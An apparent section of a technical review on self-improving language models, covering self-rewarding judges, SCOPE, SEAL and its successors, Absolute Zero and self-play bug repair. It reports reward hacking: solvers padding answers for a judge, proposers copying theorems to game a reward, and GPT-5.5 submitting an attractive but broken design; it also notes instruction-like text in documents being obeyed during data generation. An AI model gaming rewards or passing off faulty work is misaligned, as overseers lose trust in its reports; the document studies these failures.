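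Length bias is the best-documented case. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested a self-rewarding baseline with length control switched off for one round. The raw win rate was higher than with the control (36.1% against 35.4%), but the length-corrected win rate was lower (34.7% against 35.5%), so the longer answers looked like an improvement only by the raw measure. A separate grader doesn't necessarily avoid this bias. When the paper used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge in the first round, the length-corrected win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, which the paper suggests may be due to that model's own length bias.

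Shared weights could also lead a model to favour its own work over people's. This would matter less in a loop like Yuan and colleagues', where the model wrote all the candidates, than in one where the model compares its answers with human ones and could reject the examples that would correct it. Even the strongest models may still need such examples. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees.

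Automated judges also have difficulty with work that looks good but is faulty. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its 3D model was untextured and malformed. The center built an automated judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but it still considers human judges necessary.

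### A frozen judge with a document

One current response is to stop training the judge and give it information that the model answering the question lacks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) starts with three copies of one model. The proposer, or "Challenger", reads a Wikipedia article, runs further searches and sets an open-ended task, such as a summary, a plan or an essay. The solver sees only the task and must search for the relevant facts. The frozen judge sees the proposer's documents, writes three to five criteria for a good answer and marks each as met or not. The solver's main reward is the share of criteria its answer meets.

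If its prompt included an article on bread storage, such a judge could check whether an answer explains that refrigeration makes bread go stale faster. Answer A would pass and answer B would fail, whatever the model would have said without the article. The check is then partly independent of the model, because people wrote the article.

After three rounds, average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose for all three models tested. The comparison column shows the same models' scores after training on about 9,000 curated prompts, with criteria written by more capable models.

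| Model | Before | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored these benchmarks, so the gains could partly reflect what model judges score highly. But the models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, where length or polish should matter less. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5 of its 10.4 points in the first round, when the models also learned the format for making several searches, so some of those 6.5 points probably reflect the format more than better research or writing.

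Freezing the judge didn't stop the other two copies from exploiting it. Kwan and colleagues normally reduce the reward for answers longer than about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they removed this penalty for Qwen3-8B, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and shortened its reasoning to make room for them. Its average dropped to 32.8, below where it started. Separately, they removed the judge's checks that each task was clear and related to its article. The proposer then drifted towards generic tasks that earned it a good reward but taught the solver little, and the average ended at 37.4. Both versions did about as well as the full method for two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failures.

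The proposer also had to keep training. When its weights were fixed after the first round, Qwen3-8B reached only 40.5, because the tasks became too easy for the improving solver. The experiments didn't test a judge that trained alongside the proposer and solver, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from freezing the judge.

In experiments by Kwan and colleagues, the size of the model that wrote the marking criteria mattered more than the size of the model that marked the answers. Varying the marking model from 4 to 32 billion weights changed the solver's average score by only 0.7 points. Replacing the usual 8-billion-weight criteria writer with a 4-billion-weight model lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion-weight model raised it by just 0.5. For a task that involved summarising a businessman's plans for a sports arena near Seattle, the 4-billion-weight model's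 criteria required the "key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic would contain. The 8-billion-weight model's criteria required answers to mention the $150 million project, the 2001 proposal and the purchase of a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003.

Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that improves along with the model, but SCOPE's judge does not. In a longer run with Qwen3-8B, gains shrank from 2.0 points in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth, though the average was still rising when it reached 44.8 at the end of the experiment.

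## Models that write their own fine-tuning data

A developer can fine-tune a model on a document so that the model knows its contents without having it in the prompt. This barely works with a short passage. When Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on single Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on questions about them rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training makes the passage's wording more probable, but questions usually express the same facts in different words.

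In SEAL, a model rewrites material as notes, as students often do, and then trains on them. Zweiger and colleagues call these notes a self-edit, a term that also covers any training settings the model chooses. The reward for a self-edit depends on how well the model does on a test after training on it. The self-edit is not graded on how it reads, unlike the answers in a self-rewarding loop.

### Two nested loops

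The inner loop is supervised fine-tuning. Given a context $C$, such as a passage, a model with weights $\theta$ writes a self-edit $SE$ consisting of texts $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights $\phi$, called an adapter, to reduce

$$L_{\text{inner}}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta+\phi}(s_i)$$

which gives an updated model $\theta' = \theta + \phi$. The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W + BA$. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-32 adapter has 256,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

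The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. Each context comes with a test $\tau$, such as a set of questions about the passage. The reward $r(SE, \tau, \theta)$ is 1 if the updated model does better on the test than the model did before, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{SE \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\left[r(SE, \tau, \theta)\right]\right]$$

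This looks like STaR's objective, with a self-edit in place of a solution and a whole training run in place of the answer check. The difference is that $\theta$ now matters in two ways, because it determines both which self-edits the model writes and how much the model learns from them. Zweiger and colleagues cannot differentiate through the fine-tuning and the test, so they treat the reward as a fixed number. For $N$ contexts with $M$ self-edits each, that leaves

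$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(SE_{ij} \mid C_i)$$

Like STaR, this method fine-tunes the model on its successes, using the ReST-EM form of rejection sampling described earlier. The researchers chose ReST-EM because training was unstable with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement learning method. They had to generate and test new self-edits in every round, since notes that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

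### Notes on a bakery

Suppose the passage reads: "The Harrow Street bakery opened in 1931. A flood ruined its ovens in 1953, and two years later the owners moved the business to Mill Hill." The prompt asks for a list of implications, and the model writes:

- The bakery spent more than 20 years on Harrow Street.
- Flood water destroyed the bakery's ovens.
- The bakery moved to Mill Hill in 1955.

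Each line becomes a separate training text, as does the passage itself, and the inner loop trains the model on the full set ten times. The updated model then answers five questions without seeing the passage, including "What ruined the ovens of the Harrow Street bakery?" Suppose it gets three right, up from one before the update. A vaguer self-edit, such as "Floods can be costly for small businesses", might leave the score at one.

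In the experiments with passages, the model wrote five self-edits for each passage. The researchers tested each self-edit three times with different random seeds and kept the one with the best average score. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the adapter, to produce that self-edit when given the passage. This outer loop is meant to teach the model how to take notes rather than the contents of any particular passage. After this training, the model can write notes on a new passage and learn its contents by training a new adapter on them.

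A false note would also become training text. If the list included the false note "The bakery closed for good in 1953", the test would reveal the error only if a question depended on it.

### Absorbing Wikipedia passages

The main experiment used SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a phrase from the passage, so the test mostly measures recall of stated facts. Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion weights, went through two rounds of the outer loop with 50 passages in each. The researchers then evaluated it on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

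Training on a passage plus notes by the original Qwen model gave 39.7% accuracy. With notes Qwen wrote after the two rounds, accuracy rose to 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, gave 46.3%. The 0.7-point difference is about seven questions, so the two results are more safely treated as a tie. That is still a good result for a small model, although GPT-4.1 was not trained to write notes for Qwen.

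The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Before outer loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
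| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage worked better than two rounds of training with the original instruction. The outer loop improved results with every prompt, but a person could get a similar gain by changing a few words of the prompt.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less favourable to SEAL when the model learns all 200 passages in one training run, with five self-edits for each. In the June 2025 version of the paper, SEAL scored 43.8% and GPT-4.1's notes scored 39.4%. A later revision put SEAL slightly behind, at 58.2% to 59.4%, according to SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025).

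### Simple prompts with more text

Five self-edits per passage is a small amount of training text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 58.2% for that setting, then scales up to 3,200 texts per passage, about 4,000 times as much text as the original passages contain. Its own method has no outer loop. Tang, Wang and colleagues wrote seven prompts based on research into how people learn and used each one repeatedly. The prompts ask for things like key concepts, case studies and a discussion between two readers. As in SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the texts and learned from them.

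| Source of the training text | Accuracy on the 974 questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| One prompt asking for a paraphrase | 86.9% |
| One prompt asking for questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Seven prompts (SPA) | 91.3% |

The untrained model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt, so SPA had recovered nearly everything the model could get from reading them. SEAL was ahead at the smallest scale but was already behind at 27 texts per passage.

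The likely reason is repetition. Repetitive text compresses better, and when Tang and colleagues compressed the generated texts, SEAL's shrank by a factor of 19 and SPA's by a factor of about 4. They also tested a single prompt asking for implications, the same kind of instruction that SEAL starts from. Without reinforcement learning, it reached 85.5% with less than a fifth as much text as SEAL used to reach 74.2%. This suggests that the outer loop made the notes worse in bulk, even though it improved each one individually. SEAL's reward scores each self-edit separately, so it does not reward a set of notes for differing from earlier sets.

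In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write the instructions as well. In each round, Qwen3-8B wrote five templates, each with an instruction for creating training text and a set of training settings. They tried every template on 50 passages and trained the model on the successful results. One version also gave the model the two best and two worst templates so far, taken from an archive. That version peaked at 45.1%, better than SEAL's original "implications" instruction but worse than the human-written "rewrite" instruction, which reached 50.3% in the same set-up. Without the archive, the model only matched "implications". In both versions, the templates soon became very similar. The archive helped for a while but could also speed up this convergence, and Cheong and colleagues suggest that the loop may need an explicit reward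 for novelty.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

SEAL's other experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The self-edit here is a short form rather than notes. The model fills it in with four yes-or-no choices about extra training examples, such as rotated or resized copies of the grids. It also sets the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text count towards the loss. Existing code then creates the examples and runs the fine-tuning.

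Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights and no special training on ARC. Most of the puzzles were too hard for it, so they selected 19 that it could solve after fine-tuning with the best settings people had found, and used 11 for training and 8 for evaluation. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 15 self-edits, and the outer loop reinforced those that led to a correct solution within a limited number of training steps.

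The model then wrote five self-edits for each of the eight evaluation puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct solution. Before the outer loop, the success rate was 20%. With only the examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. The human-chosen settings scored 100%, as expected from how the researchers picked the puzzles.

The 72.5% is therefore not a score on ARC as a whole. Since one fixed group of settings works for all eight puzzles, the model may have learned only a good default. The experiment doesn't show that it can choose different settings for different puzzles.

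### Compute and test questions

Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a model and then asking it questions. One round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three runs of each. These 750 tests took about six hours on two H100 chips. At 30 seconds per test, 100,000 tests would occupy the same hardware for about five weeks. By contrast, STaR's check only compares two answers.

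*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tunes a model on passages and their implications, then uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train it to answer questions about them. Subtracting the weights before GRPO from the weights afterwards gives a "skill vector". The aim is to add this vector to a model fine-tuned on other passages, which would save the compute needed to repeat the reinforcement learning.

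Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's creators, told VentureBeat that updating a model's weights while it is in use would require new infrastructure. In MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger said that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions and reference answers, and GPT-4.1 only judged whether the model's answers matched. The ARC puzzles likewise came with correct output grids. A trained SEAL model can take notes on a new passage without any questions, but the outer loop can't train on ordinary documents because it needs a test for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt. They didn't test this, and it could bring back the problem of shared errors, since a model that has misread the passage might write a false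 note and then a question whose expected answer matches it.

A passage can also contain text that misleads the model. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examines a related method in which models create training data by generating questions about a document and answering them. If the document includes text that looks like an instruction, such as a template for refusing requests, the answering model tends to obey it, and its answer goes into the training data. Removing such passages beforehand reduced the problem while keeping nearly all of the clean text. Pari told VentureBeat that SEAL could in principle learn not to train on malicious inputs if given a suitable reward.

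### Forgetting earlier passages

A model that keeps updating itself must also retain what it already knows. The inner loop's loss covers only the current notes, so training can change weights that the model needs for something else. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The gradual decline mentioned earlier came from a test of SEAL on eight passages in succession, and accuracy on the earlier ones didn't collapse. Nothing in the training discouraged forgetting, and the researchers suggest penalizing drops in performance on earlier tasks in the reward.

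A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old material into the new training data. If the original data is no longer available, the model can generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift away from the text a model learned in pretraining. It finds that training on samples of the model's own text greatly reduces forgetting if the model has enough spare capacity. Most of these experiments used a single new task and models with no more than 46 million weights.

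*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) applies replay to a series of tasks. Before each update, a frozen copy of the model writes questions and answers about earlier tasks, which are added to the new training examples. This reduced the performance lost on earlier tasks while keeping the gains on the new one. The model could also help choose which earlier tasks to rehearse.

A model can train on its own text to rehearse what it already knows, which is a more modest goal than learning something new. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), base models trained on their own generated text, and the gains differed between models and were often temporary. SEAL's notes, by contrast, contain information from a passage that the model didn't write.

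### Sleep and dreaming

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use a modified version of SEAL and protect against forgetting in a different way, by giving the model more weights. Their model has blocks of weights that change at different rates. Fast blocks take in recent information, and slow ones store it for longer.

Before a fast block changes, the model goes through a stage called memory consolidation. A small group of new weights becomes active in the next slower block. Only these weights are trained, to make the model with the changed fast block behave as it did before the change. Part of the training rewards the new version for continuing texts as the old one did. The slower block's existing weights stay frozen, so this step cannot overwrite what they store.

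The next stage, dreaming, is based on SEAL, with self-edits renamed "dreams". Behrouz and colleagues made two main changes. To make the dreams more varied, the model also passes the text through a randomly chosen "expert" as it writes, one of several subnetworks it can switch between. It then uses gradients to estimate which dreams would be most useful for training, and only the top few, plus some random ones, go through the slow fine-tuning and testing. The reward is the same as SEAL's, so dreaming still needs a test for each context.

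In their experiments with the SQuAD passages, the scores were:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without gradient-based selection | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from dreaming, the part taken from SEAL, and Sleep's changes add only two or three points. The SEAL score for 200 passages is close to the original 43.8%, far below the revised 58.2%, so Sleep might not outperform SEAL in the newer set-up. On the ARC puzzles, Sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of three successes if both used 40 attempts.

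Other experiments tested forgetting. In one, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages it had not seen in pretraining. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well on both as when it learned each separately, while a model that relied only on material in its prompt did much worse. These experiments tested consolidation without dreaming, so they do not show how much a model would forget after many rounds of training on its own dreams.

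### Changing the weights directly

In SEAL and Sleep, the model provides the text and sometimes the settings, but gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how each weight changes. In two papers from November 2026, the model does that step too. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model spends up to 30 rounds in a Python session examining its own weights and comparing its internal activity on questions it got right and wrong. It then writes a program that constructs a change to the weights. The edited model makes the next edit. The method uses separate sets of problems to screen the edits, decide which to accept and measure the final result.

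In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights used its own failed answers to make itself more accurate and to repair a damaged copy of itself, without help from a stronger model. It tested each edit by having the edited and original versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The method doesn't need reinforcement learning, which SEAL requires before its self-edits become useful, but it still needs problems on which to compare the two versions.

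## Absolute Zero: one model that sets and solves its own problems

A model that edits its own weights still needs problems to test the edits on, and in most of the methods so far, people supplied those problems. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, the model writes its own problems, which are questions about short Python programs. The correct answers come from running the programs, so a wrong answer isn't counted as right even if the model makes the same error when proposing a problem and when solving it.

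### Three questions about one program

Every task starts from a triplet: a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to work out the rest. Suppose the model writes this program, for a bakery whose customers empty one tray before starting on the next:

```python
def f(trays, sold):
    left = []
    for rolls in trays:
        taken = min(rolls, sold)
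        sold = sold - taken
        left.append(rolls - taken)
    return left
```

It also writes an input, `[8, 8, 8], 10`, meaning three trays of eight rolls and ten rolls sold. Python runs the program and returns `[0, 6, 8]`, because the customers finish the first tray and take two rolls from the second.

In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. It has to follow the loop tray by tray, keeping track of how many sold rolls it still has to subtract.

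In an abduction task, the solver is given the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, and any input that gives `[0, 6, 8]` is correct. `[5, 7, 8], 6` is therefore as good as the original input. `[0, 6, 8], 0`, where nobody buys anything, is also correct and takes hardly any reasoning to find.

In an induction task, the solver writes the program. The proposer sets the task by taking an existing program, writing several new inputs for it and adding a short message, such as "Customers empty the trays in order." Python runs the program on these inputs to get the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the other half. A program that only lists the visible pairs would fail on a hidden input such as `[3, 5], 20`, where the answer is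 `[0, 0]`. The message narrows down the possible programs, since infinitely many fit any handful of examples.

### From proposal to training task

The researchers started the model with one triplet, whose function returns its input unchanged, though they note that the model could have started without it. Before any training, the base model writes an initial set of triplets to fill a separate buffer for each task type. After that, to propose a deduction or abduction task, the proposer is shown six past triplets picked at random from the buffer and is told to write a new program that differs from them and takes several steps to reason through. For an induction task, the prompt includes one program from the other two buffers.

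Each proposed program then goes through three checks:

- It has to run on its input without an error and return something.
- It can't use any of a list of banned Python modules, including ones that start other processes, read the clock or generate random numbers.
- It has to give the same output twice.

The last check is meant to reject random programs, because a question about one has no single right answer. Two runs can miss some of them. A program that gave one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass 82% of the time, but the ban on random numbers and clocks makes such programs unlikely.

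A task that passes goes into the buffer regardless of the proposer's reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which formally describes such loops, treats this filter, the data gate, separately from the reward. The gate determines which tasks are available for training the solver, while the reward changes which tasks the proposer is likely to write next. Absolute Zero's gate checks only that a task has a definite answer, so a function that adds 1 to a number would pass even if the solver always got it right.

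### The learnability reward

The same weights $\theta$ serve as proposer and solver, with different prompts. Training aims to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,(x,\,y^{\star})}\left[r^{\text{propose}}(\tau, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r^{\text{solve}}(y, y^{\star})\right]\right]\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for the past examples in the prompt and $\tau$ for the task the model proposes. Python turns $\tau$ into a question $x$ with a correct answer $y^{\star}$, and $y$ is the solver's answer. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

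The proposer earns a learnability reward, meant to favour tasks the solver can learn from. The solver attempts each new task eight times, and $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts:

$$r^{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
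| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The reward is highest for tasks that the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets seven times the reward of a task solved in seven of eight.

Aiming for nearly impossible tasks is still a poor strategy for the proposer, because eight attempts can't reliably tell a very hard task from an impossible one. If the solver's true chance of success is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time and the proposer gets nothing. For a true chance of $p$, the average reward is

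$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The second term removes the reward of 1 that $1 - \bar r$ would give when every attempt fails. The result is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts the best target solve rate at around 0.2 for a rescaled version of this reward.

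The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted, so the model also learns to write programs that run.

### One update with six averages

Each training step uses 64 examples for each combination of role and task type, and a single update changes the weights for all of them. The method, Task-Relative REINFORCE++, compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type:

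$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

With two roles and three task types, there are six averages $\mu$ and six standard deviations $\sigma$. Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks right but only 20% of induction tasks, with no formatting errors. A correct deduction then scores +0.5 and a correct induction +2. With one shared average and standard deviation, both would score +1, and success on the harder induction tasks would carry less weight in the update.

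A correct answer to a question the solver always gets right still scores above zero if the solver gets some other tasks of that type wrong. In GRPO, that answer would score zero.

### Results from 2025 on small models

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which use the triplet format. The table's overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. Open-Reasoner-Zero and AceCoder are models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning on existing problems.

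| Model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero training | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with AceCoder training | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The coder model's overall score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best model trained on curated problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it trained only on questions about code. These results were strong for small models in 2025 and made Absolute Zero the best-known example of a model that sets its own problems.

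The comparison with Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6 is uneven because the two models had different starting points. Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the plain Qwen model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it began from the same model. Absolute Zero's lead also depends on averaging mathematics and coding scores. Models trained on curated mathematics problems did better in mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8, but most of them were weaker at coding.

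The transfer from code to mathematics looks more robust. The paper reports that its two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated coding problems. Four of those six started from instruction-tuned models that were already better at mathematics and had less room to improve. But the other two started from the same coder model as the Absolute Zero model that gained 15.2 points, and they gained only 3.6 and 4.6.

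Larger coder models improved more, with overall scores rising by 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. The trend was weaker for the plain Qwen models, whose scores rose by 7.0 points at 7B and about 8 at 14B. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, the plain 14B model's score fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, started much lower, at 16.0, and rose to 19.2. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on human-written mathematics problems, raised the same model to 20.5. The Llama model also produced the alarming reasoning trace that the researchers called an "uh-oh moment".

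The tasks became harder during training. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 800 deduction questions from different stages of a run and had two 7B models try each one eight times. Questions from later stages had lower success rates and drew longer answers. Zhao and colleagues also measured an increase in the complexity and variety of the programs.

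### How much does the proposer learn?

The paper's abstract describes a model that learns to propose "tasks that maximize its own learning progress". If that is what drives the gains, they should shrink a great deal when the proposer gets no training. The researchers tested this, along with several other changes, on the plain 7B model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
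| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past triplets in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Leaving the proposer untrained reduced the model's improvement by 1.4 points, from 7.0 to 5.6. Removing the past examples from the proposer's prompt mattered more, reducing the improvement by 3.0 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of the method, and suggest that learning two roles at once might cause them to interfere with each other.

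*CompassPlay* (2026), a later replication, points the same way. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B three times with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward for the proposer, using different random seeds, and once with only the solver trained. The average coding score rose from 46.6% before training to 56.9% with the proposer's reward and 55.0% without it. The average mathematics score was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. Mathematics scores varied by about a point across the three runs with the reward, so the 0.3-point difference means little, and one solver-only run isn't enough to estimate the coding difference reliably.

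Wei and colleagues found much the same with software bugs. A proposer rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well as one whose reward also depended on the solver's success rate. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what made a task hard. The exact form of the reward also seems to matter little. When Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's reward to favour tasks with a 50% success rate, validation accuracy fell by 2%.

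*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), by contrast, found that freezing the proposer limited the solver's performance. SCOPE's results also worsened when its proposer stopped training after the first round. The results may differ because the proposer in the solver-only version of Absolute Zero still changes. It shares weights with the solver, so training the solver alters it too, and the past examples in its prompt keep changing. A frozen proposer keeps the same weights while the solver trains.

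These experiments suggest that the solver benefits from a supply of new tasks that changes as it improves. The evidence that the model learns what to practise is much weaker. Most of the gain in the original experiment came from practising three kinds of checkable task whose format the researchers designed.

Other attempts to steer the proposer did little better. Zhao and colleagues tried extra rewards for complex or unusual programs and saw no significant difference. They also asked the model to build programs out of earlier ones, so that the programs would get progressively harder, but it often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged. Starting the buffer with human-written problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, raised coding scores at first, but they levelled off at about the same point as without them, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

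### Difficulty and usefulness

Part of the problem is that the learnability reward measures difficulty, not learning progress. Two tasks can have the same 25% success rate even if one teaches a widely useful skill and the other a trick that never comes up again. Wei and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a proposer keeps setting long multiplication problems and adds digits whenever the solver improves. The proposer could earn the maximum reward indefinitely while the solver practised nothing else. The argument is theoretical, but it applies to Absolute Zero as well as to their own system.

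An existing method called SOAR measures learning progress directly by training a copy of the solver on some proposed tasks and testing it on other problems. This takes a lot of compute. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work for one processor). *CompassPlay* instead estimates learning progress with less compute, and ran 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours.

That estimate compares two gradients. One, $g$, shows how training on the correct solution to a proposed task would change the solver's weights. The other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, does the same for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

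$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means a small training step on the task should also help with the reference problems, and a value near 0 means it should make little difference. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn no such reward, as in Absolute Zero.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward raised the coding average from 56.9% to 58.4% and the mathematics average from 47.7% to 50.4%. Some of the gain came from extra computation, because the run with this reward took longer than the run with the original reward, which used 71 GPU-hours. When both runs were compared at 69 GPU-hours, the new reward led by about 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The method also needs a small set of human problems with worked solutions, which Absolute Zero was designed to do without.

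The new reward could also be exploited. In a second experiment, the models worked on theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The proposer's prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference's gradient was to propose the same theorem again, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies. The checker did not prevent this because it tested only whether proofs were correct, not whether theorems were new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the share of near copies to below 0.5%.

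### Bugs in real software

Wei and colleagues object that Absolute Zero's model, which practises only on its own short programs, can learn a great deal about Python but not about how people build large software projects. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, the model therefore plants bugs in existing projects and then tries to repair them.

The model receives a project with all the software needed to run it, but no list of known bugs and no instructions for running the tests. As the proposer, it explores the project, works out how to run the tests and breaks something, for example by deleting the code that updates a shop's stock after a sale. It then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it gets the broken project and the missing tests, which describe what the code should do.

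Before a bug becomes a task, a series of automatic checks confirms that:

- the original project passes the chosen tests;
- enough of those tests fail once the bug is in place;
- weakening the tests hides some of the failures;
- every file the proposer changed contributes to the bug.

To protect the check on the solver's repair, the system also deletes the project's version history, where the solver might find the original code, and restores the original test files before testing the repair. If a repair fails, the system can present the resulting code as a new, more complicated bug. The proposer receives 1.8 times Absolute Zero's learnability reward, minus 0.8, for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one.

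The experiment used a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model from Meta, from before its reinforcement learning stage. After 150 steps of self-play, its score had risen by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It kept scoring higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written bug descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language and the self-play tasks did not, so the model had learned more than the format of its own tasks.

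The instructions for creating bugs affected how much the model improved. When simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and it improved least. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes from the project's history worked best. Training only the solver, on bugs from earlier self-play runs, gave worse results than the full loop. Training only the proposer made the model worse at repairs than it had been at the start.

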